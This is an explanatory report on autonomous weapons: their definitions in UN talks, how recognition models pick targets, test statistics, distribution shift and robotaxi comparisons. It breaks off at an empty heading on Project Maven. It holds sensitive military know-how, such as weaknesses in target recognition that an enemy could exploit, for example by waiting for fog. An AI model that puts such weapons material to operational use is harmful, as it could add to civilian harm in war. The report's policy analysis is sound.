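# Explainability, hidden bias and reliability of autonomous weapons outside test conditions

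## What autonomous weapons are and how they recognise targets

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A person still launches it or switches it on, and people decide beforehand what kind of target it may attack, but nobody approves the strike on a particular vehicle, radar or soldier. Sensors and software identify and select the target, so the weapon depends on their ability to tell one thing from another wherever a commander uses it. Armed forces test weapons on ranges and in simulations, which only partly resemble war. States are already developing and using autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), so how far anyone can trust them outside test conditions is a practical question.

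### Definitions

United Nations documents refer to autonomous weapons as lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, characterised such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The version that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 makes two main changes. The components now need only be "operating together", and the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

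Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change from integration to operating together may widen the category considerably. In a network of sensors and launchers, one machine may detect a possible target, another confirm it and a third fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. The component that recognises the target may therefore be far from the one that carries the explosive.

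Just before the adoption, the group's chair stated for the record, according to the automatic United Nations transcript, that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A system still meets the characterisation if an operator has only described the class of target in advance. It falls outside when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway's delegate had given examples a few days earlier, in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript. One enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target, and one convoy of tanks moving down one road is a specific group. "Enemy vehicles" is a class, and a weapon that searches for members of a class is autonomous.

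No definition of autonomous weapons is universally accepted. The chair called the UN wording a "working characterization", and the December draft left room for later changes and for excluding certain types of system. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, both define autonomous weapons by their ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention. But Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that there is no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. If selection includes the operator's choice of a category of target, it is partly a human act even in the most independent weapon, whereas the machine does all of it if selection covers only the search for an individual member of that category.

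### Three types of weapon

Air-defence systems are the oldest examples. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to protect ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since acquired it. It searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires and assesses the result with no operator input during the engagement. Navies use it mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. According to Sari, the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that the Phalanx is not autonomous because it detects targets by parameters that a controller has specified and does not select them by its own reasoning.

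Loitering munitions stay in the air over an area until they find a target, and usually destroy themselves in attacking it. The Israeli Harpy searches a predefined zone for radar emissions, compares each signal with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. An ordinary anti-radiation missile also homes in on radar signals, but a crew that fires one at a particular air-defence radar has selected the target, whereas the Harpy's crew selects only a type of target and an area to search.

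The Turkish Kargu-2 is a less certain case. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, describes the Kargu as a small explosive drone that a soldier normally controls remotely. A UN panel reported that it was used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and that it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari seems right to caution that, even taken at face value, the panel's account does not establish that the drone developed and validated a target entirely on board.

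Drones that guide themselves only in the last stretch are a borderline case. A pilot flies the drone by video link, marks a vehicle on the screen and hands over control to onboard software, which follows the vehicle until impact. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link close to the target. Since the pilot chose the vehicle, the drone is closer to a homing missile than to a Harpy. But if the operator widens the settings so that the drone may lock on to any vehicle of a given type within a search area, the drone is selecting its own target. According to Asia Times, one-way attack drones can already select their targets, and events in Ukraine have strengthened fears of a slide towards full autonomy. The same drone can be used in either way, and someone watching a strike may be unable to tell whether the pilot or the software chose the target.

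### Why decision-support systems belong in the evidence

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who decides whether to attack. The best-known American example is Project Maven, a Department of Defense programme that uses computer vision to detect, classify and track objects in drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. It annotates this material for human analysts. Maven is not a weapon, because it applies no force and a person makes at least one decision between its output and any strike.

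Maven is still relevant here because it needs recognition models similar to those of a drone that hunts for vehicles, and much more is publicly known about Maven, including some figures for its accuracy, than about the software inside weapons. As Sari notes, a headquarters has far more computing power and far more sources of information than a drone can carry, so Maven's results may well overstate how a small weapon would perform. Some decision-support systems inform a choice that the operator still has to make, while others reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software has proposed.

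### From sensor to attack

A drone searching for tanks, for example, uses a camera to turn the scene below into a grid of numbers. Other weapons use radar, infrared or a radio receiver. A recognition model, the trained component that labels what a sensor detects, takes the grid and gives each object a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 for "tank" can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked that nine in ten objects with that score really are tanks.

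The designers or the operator set a threshold, say 0.8, and the software discards every detection that scores lower. The remaining detections must also satisfy an engagement rule, which sets further conditions for an attack. For example, the object must lie inside the permitted area, and the time allowed for the mission must not have run out. The December 2025 draft proposed limits of this sort on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Such limits can keep a weapon out of a town, but they cannot correct a wrong label. A tractor that the model has labelled "tank" will pass every one of them if it is in the permitted area during the permitted time.

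In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, which Sari sets out in detail, military staff first locate and describe a candidate target. They check the quality of the intelligence, review whether the object is a lawful military objective and rank it against others. The crew must then positively identify it before firing. An autonomous weapon performs only the last part of this sequence. People have approved the category of target beforehand, and a match score above a set threshold then counts as both validation and approval, replacing several human checks on the individual object.

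Two kinds of software can do the matching. In the older kind, engineers write a rule, such as attacking anything that flies towards the ship above a certain speed, or anything whose radar signal matches an entry in the library. An engineer can read such a rule and work out what would satisfy it, even if the rule is a bad one. Nobody has managed to write a dependable rule for recognising a tank that stands half under trees, so for such targets developers use the second kind, a model trained on examples. They collect thousands of images, called the training data, and have people label them. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the model's labels largely agree with the human ones. Developers keep a separate set of labelled images, the test data, out of the training and count the model's errors on it, because a model can score well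 on the images it was trained on simply by fitting their peculiarities.

Sari observes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons chiefly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and warplanes, in places where civilians are mostly absent. Machine learning allows such weapons to search busier places and to target objects that look much like their civilian counterparts.

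### A worked example: 1,000 vehicles

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 20 of them are lawful targets. In tests, the recognition model found 95% of targets and wrongly flagged 3% of everything else. At those rates, it flags 19 of the 20 targets and about 29 of the other 980 vehicles. About 60% of its 48 alarms are therefore false positives, meaning vehicles that are flagged as lawful targets but are not.

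The cause is the rarity of targets. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are lawful targets, *t* the share of targets that the model finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 2%, this comes to about 40%. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were lawful targets, the same model would flag 190 of them and 24 other vehicles, so almost nine in ten alarms would be correct. A developer who quotes only the 95% and the 3% has left out *p*, without which readers can't work out how often an attack would hit the wrong vehicle.

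Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets. The first row below repeats the example, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for higher thresholds.

| Threshold | Targets found | Others wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Targets missed | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 19 | 29 | 1 | 40% |
| Medium | 85% | 1% | 17 | 10 | 3 | 63% |
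| High | 70% | 0.2% | 14 | 2 | 6 | 88% |

At the high setting the model wrongly flags 2 vehicles instead of 29, but it misses 6 of the 20 targets. Only a model that separated the two groups perfectly could avoid both kinds of error, so someone has to decide how many missed tanks to accept in order to spare one civilian lorry. With a decision-support system, an analyst who has enough time and a clear enough picture can review the 48 alarms raised at the lower setting and reject the false ones. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever satisfies its engagement rule, without that review.

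### The legal rules at stake

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, contains three rules that bear directly on such errors. Distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require constant care to spare civilians. Among other things, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

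A recognition model is mainly relevant to the factual questions in distinction and verification. The label "lorry" does not show whether the lorry is carrying shells or wounded people, and no confidence score measures military advantage. The ICRC (2026) holds that all three rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and that people must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful.

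### Three separate problems

The ICRC also objects to weapons whose opaque workings keep the user from "understanding, predicting or explaining" their output. A weapon can have one of these failings without the others. A rule that fires at anything hotter than a set temperature is easy to explain, but it would be disastrous in a town, where the weapon would also fire at civilian sources of heat.

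Reliability is the probability that a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. Suppose a drone finds 95 out of every 100 tanks on a dry test range but only 60 out of every 100 after a snowfall. Even if its misses follow no pattern among the tanks, the drone is unreliable in snow, and a commander who has seen only the results from the dry range would not know this.

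Bias is systematic error that affects some groups, objects or places more than others. Suppose all 29 false alarms in the earlier example involved the 100 pickup trucks that local farmers drive, because most pickups in the training images carried machine guns. The overall error rate would still be 3%, but the rate for the farmers' trucks would be 29%. A test that reports only the average would not reveal this difference.

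Explainability is how well people can account for a system's output in terms that a given person can use. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a lorry that was indeed carrying a rocket launcher, so the model made no error. Investigators recover the image, the label and a score of 0.93, but they still cannot tell whether the model responded to the launcher or to the muddy track under the lorry.

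## Reliability: what a test result can and cannot show

Reliability is easier to measure than bias or explainability, because testers can count failures without knowing what caused them. The figure means little without the conditions and the time or number of uses it refers to. Engineers also attach a confidence level, because a test covers only a sample of what a system might do. In an example from ASTM, a standards organisation, "R99C90" at 2,000 hours means 99% reliability over that time, demonstrated with 90% confidence.

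American defence programmes typically state an average time between failures instead. STAT T&E COE (2013), a US defence centre for test statistics, describes an imaginary drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. It passes the test if it fails no more than once in 300 hours of flight. A drone that failed every 100 hours on average would have about a one-in-five chance of passing, so a pass gives roughly 80% confidence that the drone averages more than 100 hours between failures.

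Failure is less obvious in a weapon that selects its own targets than in an engine, because someone has to decide whether to count missed tanks, attacks on civilian lorries or both. The consequences differ so much that wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on anything that is not a lawful target, need to be counted separately.

### Robustness, predictability and safety

Robustness is how little performance falls when conditions change. The earlier drone, which did well on a dry range and badly in snow, is not robust. A robust system can still perform poorly, as a drone would if it found only 60 of 100 tanks in both places.

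Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a system will do in given circumstances. A pressure-activated landmine may work almost every time, but it predictably fails at distinction because it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, uses the landmine to show that testers need few measurements when they understand what triggers a weapon. It also points out that armed forces can plan around behaviour that is bad but predictable. If a seeker always fails in the hour after sunset, a crew can avoid using it then. They cannot do this with a seeker that fails just as often but at times nobody can foresee.

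Safety is about harm to people. A drone that turns back whenever its camera image is poor may complete only half of its missions, which makes it unreliable, but turning back harms nobody. A landmine that explodes whenever someone steps on it is reliable but unsafe.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose that a weapon has a probability *p* of a wrongful engagement in each trial. The chance that one trial is clean is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Testers who have seen no failure therefore look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

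(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would have made a run without failures less likely, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

According to the approximation, a system must complete 3,000 trials without a wrongful engagement to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. The exact equation gives 2,995, as does the documentation for `reliability`, a Python library for such calculations.

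| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If one trial fails, showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. That standard is not particularly strict. If it applies to each civilian vehicle that a weapon examines, a weapon that just meets it would still attack about one of the 980 in the earlier example.

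O'Reilly's *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* explains that a test run without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate but does not estimate it. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the true rate could be 1 in 1,500 or 1 in a million. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists independent events and a constant probability of failure as conditions for this limit. Applying the limit to a war also requires that the trials resemble that war.

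### How many trials weapons programmes can afford

Public test results for the Small Diameter Bomb II, an American glide bomb, are unusually complete. People supply its targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but its seeker combines radar, infrared and laser sensors, and software interprets what they detect. According to *SDB II*, an entry in the fiscal year 2019 report of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), F-15E crews released 59 of these bombs between June 2018 and May 2019. Forty-five worked, nine failed, and DOT&E treated the other five as "no tests". Three of the failures came from the algorithms or the seeker, and the rest had causes such as a faulty gyroscope or cryptographic software.

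Nine failures in 54 valid releases give a failure rate of 17%, with a 95% upper bound of about 27%. Even 59 releases without a failure would only have lowered that bound to about 5%. The Aviationist's *StormBreaker SDB II Achieves 100% Success Rate During F-35C Testing* (2024) counts 138 developmental and operational flight tests before the bomb's approval for the F-15E in 2020. If all 138 had succeeded, the bound would still have been about 2%.

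Other recent test programmes have been even smaller. In fiscal year 2024, the same bomb had two successful operational tests on the F/A-18 and none on the F-35, and DOT&E listed test range availability among the causes of delay. FlightGlobal reported that the AARGM-ER, a new American anti-radiation missile, had three tests in fiscal year 2025, one of which succeeded. DOT&E's *Precision Strike Missile (PrSM)* urged the US Army to provide more resources so that the missile's reliability testing could reach statistical confidence.

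Cost explains much of this. Defense Mirror's *U.S. Navy, Lockheed Execute Four-Missile LRASM Flight Test in New Configuration* gives a price of $3.24 million for each LRASM anti-ship missile in fiscal year 2024. At that price, 2,995 live shots would cost about $9.7 billion. They would also use more than five times the 549 missiles that the US Air Force planned to buy from 2025 to 2029. The same number of tests with a $1,000 drone would cost only about $3 million. But DOT&E says that range safety, security and logistics also constrain live testing, and a test range differs from a battlefield however cheap the weapon is.

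Testers can try out a seeker without dropping the bomb. During the same operational trials, the programme carried the glide bomb's seeker on aircraft for more than 2,260 runs at targets, in varied terrain and weather. The runs came in 20 rounds of flights, and those in the same round probably shared much of their weather, scenery and targets. If so, they are worth far fewer than 2,260 independent trials, well short of 2,995. The runs also did not test anything that happens after release.

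### Why the failure rate depends on the mix of conditions

Suppose that a weapon fails in 1% of engagements in clear air and in 20% of engagements in fog, which blurs the outlines that a recognition model depends on. If testers run 90% of their trials in clear air, they will find a failure rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

A commander then takes the weapon to a coast where 70% of engagements happen in fog. There the rate is

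0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.3%.

The commander will see almost five times as many failures as expected from the test, even though the weapon has not changed and the testers calculated correctly. An enemy who learns of the weakness can cause even more failures by waiting for fog.

Reporting results for clear air and fog separately would be more honest, but each condition would then need enough trials of its own. In a programme of 59 releases with the same 90:10 mix, about six would be in fog. A weapon that fails 20% of the time in fog has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing all six trials (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), in which case the testers might well conclude that it works reliably in fog.

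Fog is also only one of many factors. If ten factors, such as visibility, time of day, season, terrain, type of target, viewing angle, camouflage, nearby traffic, jamming and speed, have four levels each, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying each combination once would take about two years at one trial a minute, day and night. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for every combination would take more than 3 billion trials without a failure.

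In practice, testers try some combinations and infer results for the rest. This works for aircraft flight because engineers know which physical factors matter and roughly how performance changes between two tested points. Porter and colleagues argue that testers lack this knowledge when the software is a black box, meaning nobody can see how it turns inputs into decisions. They imagine a self-driving car that has learned to find the edge of the road by the rise of the kerb or bank beside it. The car passes every test on such roads, then drives off a cliff on a road where the ground falls away at the edge.

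*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), also from the Institute for Defense Analyses, adds that random sampling does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how often each combination will occur in use. It considers ordinary testing adequate for anti-lock brakes, which decide by a simple threshold on an easily understood sensor. By the same reasoning, a weapon with a few explicit rules should be easier to assess, at least in its decisions, than one that relies on a trained recognition model.

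Testers can only vary the factors they have thought of. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) sorted California's 2023 self-driving car crashes by cause. In half, another driver hit a self-driving car from behind after it braked, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. A third followed unexpected actions by other people. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated neither kind of crash, and both emerged only on public roads. The causes of the braking remain uncertain, and shares of crashes do not show how often the cars crash. The findings still suggest that a list of test conditions drawn up in advance will have gaps, even in an industry that can test on the same streets where it operates.

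### What a software update does to earlier evidence

In the zero-failure rule, *n* counts trials of one unchanged system. Retraining a recognition model may alter millions of its internal numbers, and the new model can fail on a scene that the old one handled correctly. Earlier trials then no longer count in full towards the 2,995, though they still provide some evidence if the change was small and the developers understand its effects.

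Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had this problem in 2025. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way and drove on while its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that this behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the millions of miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed it. Engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in November. By then the company had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions.

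When developers correct a fault in a weapon, earlier test results may not hold for the new version. In tests of the glide bomb, 45 of 59 releases succeeded, and the programme put fixes for most of the failures into the next software version. DOT&E planned to evaluate the updated bombs in later trials because the 45 successes came from a version that was about to be replaced.

### When every copy fails at once

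The school-bus fault affected all 3,067 of Waymo's driverless cars because they all ran the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warned of "coherent failures" in military forces because machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment.

An average failure rate does not show this risk. Suppose a force launches 100 drones on each mission, and each drone has a 1% chance of a wrongful engagement. If the drones err independently, there will be about one wrongful engagement per mission, and the chance of ten or more in a single mission is less than one in ten million. Now suppose the drones err only when they meet a particular kind of farm vehicle, which is present on 1% of missions and which every drone mistakes for a rocket launcher. The average is still one wrongful engagement per mission, but all 100 drones attack the wrong target on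 one mission in 100, and none do on the others. A tester who flew 100 identical drones past the same scene would learn little more than by flying one.

Machines can also fail together because they depend on the same outside service. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stalled at intersections across the city. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks. Hoodline (2025) reported that Waymo's explanation centred on a backlog of confirmation requests from the cars. A remote employee can easily help one car at a dark traffic light, but when hundreds of cars ask at once, they have to wait.

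In Wuhan on 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reported that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. If so, the outage is evidence about shared networks rather than shared recognition errors. A drone that needs no radio link would avoid that kind of failure but would still have the same recognition model as every other drone in its batch.

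Human errors cluster too. A false intelligence report can mislead a whole unit, and soldiers who trained together share habits. But soldiers differ in eyesight, experience and position, so they are less likely to all misread a shape in the same way at once, and one of them may question what another has seen. An enemy who finds a pattern that fools a recognition model can use it against every weapon that carries that model.

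### Are people any better?

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people also make mistakes, so a weapon should only have to outperform the people it replaces. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called misidentification the leading cause of inadvertent engagements in combat and argued that more accurate target recognition could reduce it. Outperforming people is a reasonable standard for error rates. If a crew wrongly attacks 3 civilian vehicles in every 1,000 it examines and a weapon wrongly attacks 1, insisting on the crew would lead to more civilian deaths.

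Applying the standard takes a lot of data. It requires the number of errors and the number of opportunities for error, for both the people and the machine. Both sets of data must use the same definition of an error and come from similar places and conditions, and they must include enough errors to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Self-driving cars are probably the best example of such a comparison. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, 95% fewer than the 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. Even with a generous allowance for chance, Waymo's rate would be about 0.03 per million miles, still far below the human rate. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's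 rate was 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crash reports that it must file with the regulator and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also corrects for the roughly one third that people do not report to the police.

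Even so, the comparison has limits. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. The cities in the data get little or no snow, and most of Waymo's published results combine miles from many software releases. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. An average crash rate can also fail to reveal a fault that every car shares. The school-bus error, for example, led to no collisions, so it did not appear in the injury figures.

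Cummings rejects the claim that these cars drive better than people, arguing that remote staff help them and so all "self-driving" is human-assisted. Waymo replies that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an independent audit found its programme in line with industry practice. An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the recall, shows how much can depend on the remote staff. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other passenger vehicles also passed it.

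Waymo's figures are strong evidence that its cars and remote staff together injure fewer people than average drivers do on those streets. They do not show how the software would perform alone, as a weapon's software must when its radio link is jammed or when it acts too fast for anyone to help.

For weapons, the public data fall far short of this. Cummings notes that armed forces do not share information about how their AI performs in battle. The commission's statement covers misidentification's place among the causes of mistaken attacks, not how often soldiers misidentify what they see. To work that out, an army would need to record when soldiers examined a civilian vehicle and rightly held their fire. Road authorities estimate how many miles people drive, but there is no comparable public record of these decisions. A developer could still show that a model labels a set of test images more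 accurately than soldiers do. That would be a narrower result, because soldiers in the field can often wait, move closer or ask someone else before they shoot.

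## Novel environments: why recognition fails when conditions change

A recognition model that outperforms soldiers on a set of test images may still do worse than soldiers in places the images do not cover. The training and test data usually come from the same collection, so they share the same terrain, seasons, cameras and types of vehicle. A high score therefore shows how well the model can label more images from that collection, not how well it will do after the first snowfall or in another country. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use.

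### Three forms of distribution shift

Let *x* be an image from the weapon's sensor and *y* the correct label for the object in it. Then *p*(*x*) describes how common each kind of image is, *p*(*y*) how common each type of object is, and *p*(*y* | *x*) the probability that image *x* shows an object of type *y*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes forms of shift by which of these quantities changes.

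In a covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. A tank under snow is still a tank, but it looks different from one in the desert, and a model trained only on desert images has not been trained on snowy landscapes. The sensor can also cause this shift. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras and worn mountings that vibrate, so a drone's images may differ from its training data even over ground where it worked well a month earlier.

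In a label shift, *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*), the range of appearances of each type of object, stays the same. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 vehicles were lawful targets and 40% of the model's alarms were correct. If the enemy withdraws and only 2 targets remain, about 6% of the alarms will be correct, even though the model still finds the same share of targets and wrongly flags the same share of other vehicles.

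Confidence scores become misleading in the same way. Suppose that half of the training images showed tanks and that, with this mix, nine in ten images with a score of 0.9 showed one. A tank is then nine times as likely as something else to get that score. In an area where only 2% of vehicles are tanks, the odds that a vehicle is a tank start at 2 to 98, and a score of 0.9 raises them to 18 to 98. The chance that the image shows a tank is therefore 18/116, or about 16%, but the model still gives it a score of 0.9.

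In a concept shift, *p*(*x*) stays the same while *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. Suppose an army captures some enemy tanks and starts using them. The images look the same, but "enemy tank" is now the wrong label for some of them. Someone has to change the labels or the engagement rule, and a sharper camera would not help.

A model can also encounter unfamiliar conditions within the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a military has shown a system to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic sign so rare that the training data contain only a few pictures of it. An army might likewise approve a drone for forests based on many images of dry tracks and very few of flooded ones.

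### Shortcut learning and the tank story

During training, a model can learn any pattern that helps it match the human labels. If most tanks in the training images stand on sand and most lorries on tarmac, the model can score well by telling sand from tarmac. Relying on a cue that happens to accompany the target in the training data is called shortcut learning. Test images from the same collection contain the same coincidence, so the test does not expose the problem. When a tank drives onto a tarmac road, the model may label it a lorry.

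The usual illustration is a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it correctly labels even the photographs they held back from training, but it fails on a new set. Someone then notices that all the original photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

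The tank experiment probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected many versions of the story and found that they differ on almost everything, including the decade, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. None leads back to a report of the experiment.

The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. At a meeting in the early 1960s, a speaker presented a network that could detect tanks in pictures, and Fredkin suggested from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone confirmed this. A real project from those years matches some details of the story, but one of its researchers, Laveen Kanal, recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

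Gwern thinks this exact failure is unlikely today. Developers routinely even out the brightness of images, vary it artificially during training and check which parts of an image influence the result. Gwern also argues that biased image collections are not a particularly serious or common problem in practice, but recent experiments with radar images suggest that they can be.

### Radar experiments

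Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes, at night and in any weather. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested recognition models on MSTAR, a public American collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR that labelled 99.1% of the test images correctly. Shaya then retrained the network after blanking out a large square containing the vehicle in every training and test image. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

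The ground around the vehicles evidently differs by vehicle type in ways a network can learn. Other researchers had warned in 2004 and 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same background. When Shaya instead left only the vehicle visible, accuracy was 98.5%. A network can therefore score highly using either the vehicle or its surroundings, and researchers cannot tell from an ordinary test which it is using.

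Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced *ATRNet-STAR*, a Chinese collection much larger than MSTAR, partly to overcome MSTAR's limits. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They tested ten models in familiar conditions and then changed one condition at a time. Random guessing among the 40 types would be correct 2.5% of the time.

| Change between training and testing | Best of ten models | Worst of ten models |
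|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% | 49.0% |
| Steeper viewing angle | 43.1% | 21.8% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% | 14.9% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 12.9% |

A new frequency band lowered the best result by 7 points, while new scenes lowered it by 63. Calling a model robust therefore means little without saying which change it can withstand.

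Shaya repeated the change of scene to find out how much of the loss came from the background. The network scored 96.8% on new images from the open ground where it had trained and 22.8% in the city, factory and woodland scenes. When only a square area around the vehicle was visible in both the training and test images, it scored 30.8% in the new scenes. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but removing most of it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. The square still included some ground around the vehicle, so the background's full effect may be larger. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees also hide parts of a vehicle and add their own reflections.

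Accuracy also falls sharply when the viewing angle changes. When Shaya's network was trained with the radar pointing down at only one angle, it usually scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, explains that even a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect the radar most strongly.

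These percentages probably exaggerate the errors of a weapon that only has to tell tanks from lorries. Distinguishing 40 types of civilian vehicle is harder, and confusing two similar cars would not matter to an attacker looking for tanks. Radar images also differ from photographs, so the figures do not apply to a drone with an ordinary camera. The military trials below involve other sensors, but their public results are far less detailed.

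### The Air Force test and high confidence in wrong answers

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program first received data from a sensor searching at a slant for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from a different sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", and blamed the training data.

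The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show which of them mattered most. Simpson gave no sample size, and the Air Force does not appear to have published the data since. But the result is believable, because in Shaya's experiment a 45-degree change of angle was enough to lower accuracy to about the same level.

The high confidence is less strange than it sounds. Many recognition models compute a raw number *z* for each label and convert these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

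score for label *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

Only the differences between the raw numbers affect the scores. If "missile", "lorry" and "building" have raw numbers of 5, 2 and 1, the score for "missile" is 0.94. If the numbers are −5, −8 and −9, as they might be for an image that fits none of the labels well, the score is still 0.94. A high score therefore means that one label fits much better than the other available labels, but all of them, including the one with the high score, may be wrong.

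Developers can calibrate a model so that, for example, about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 0.9 are correct. They do this with labelled images from conditions they already know, so the calibration may not hold elsewhere, and soldiers may then have no warning of an error. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor that registers several hot radiators close together as people. If this never happened in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine until after the shooting.

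### Project Maven in new terrain

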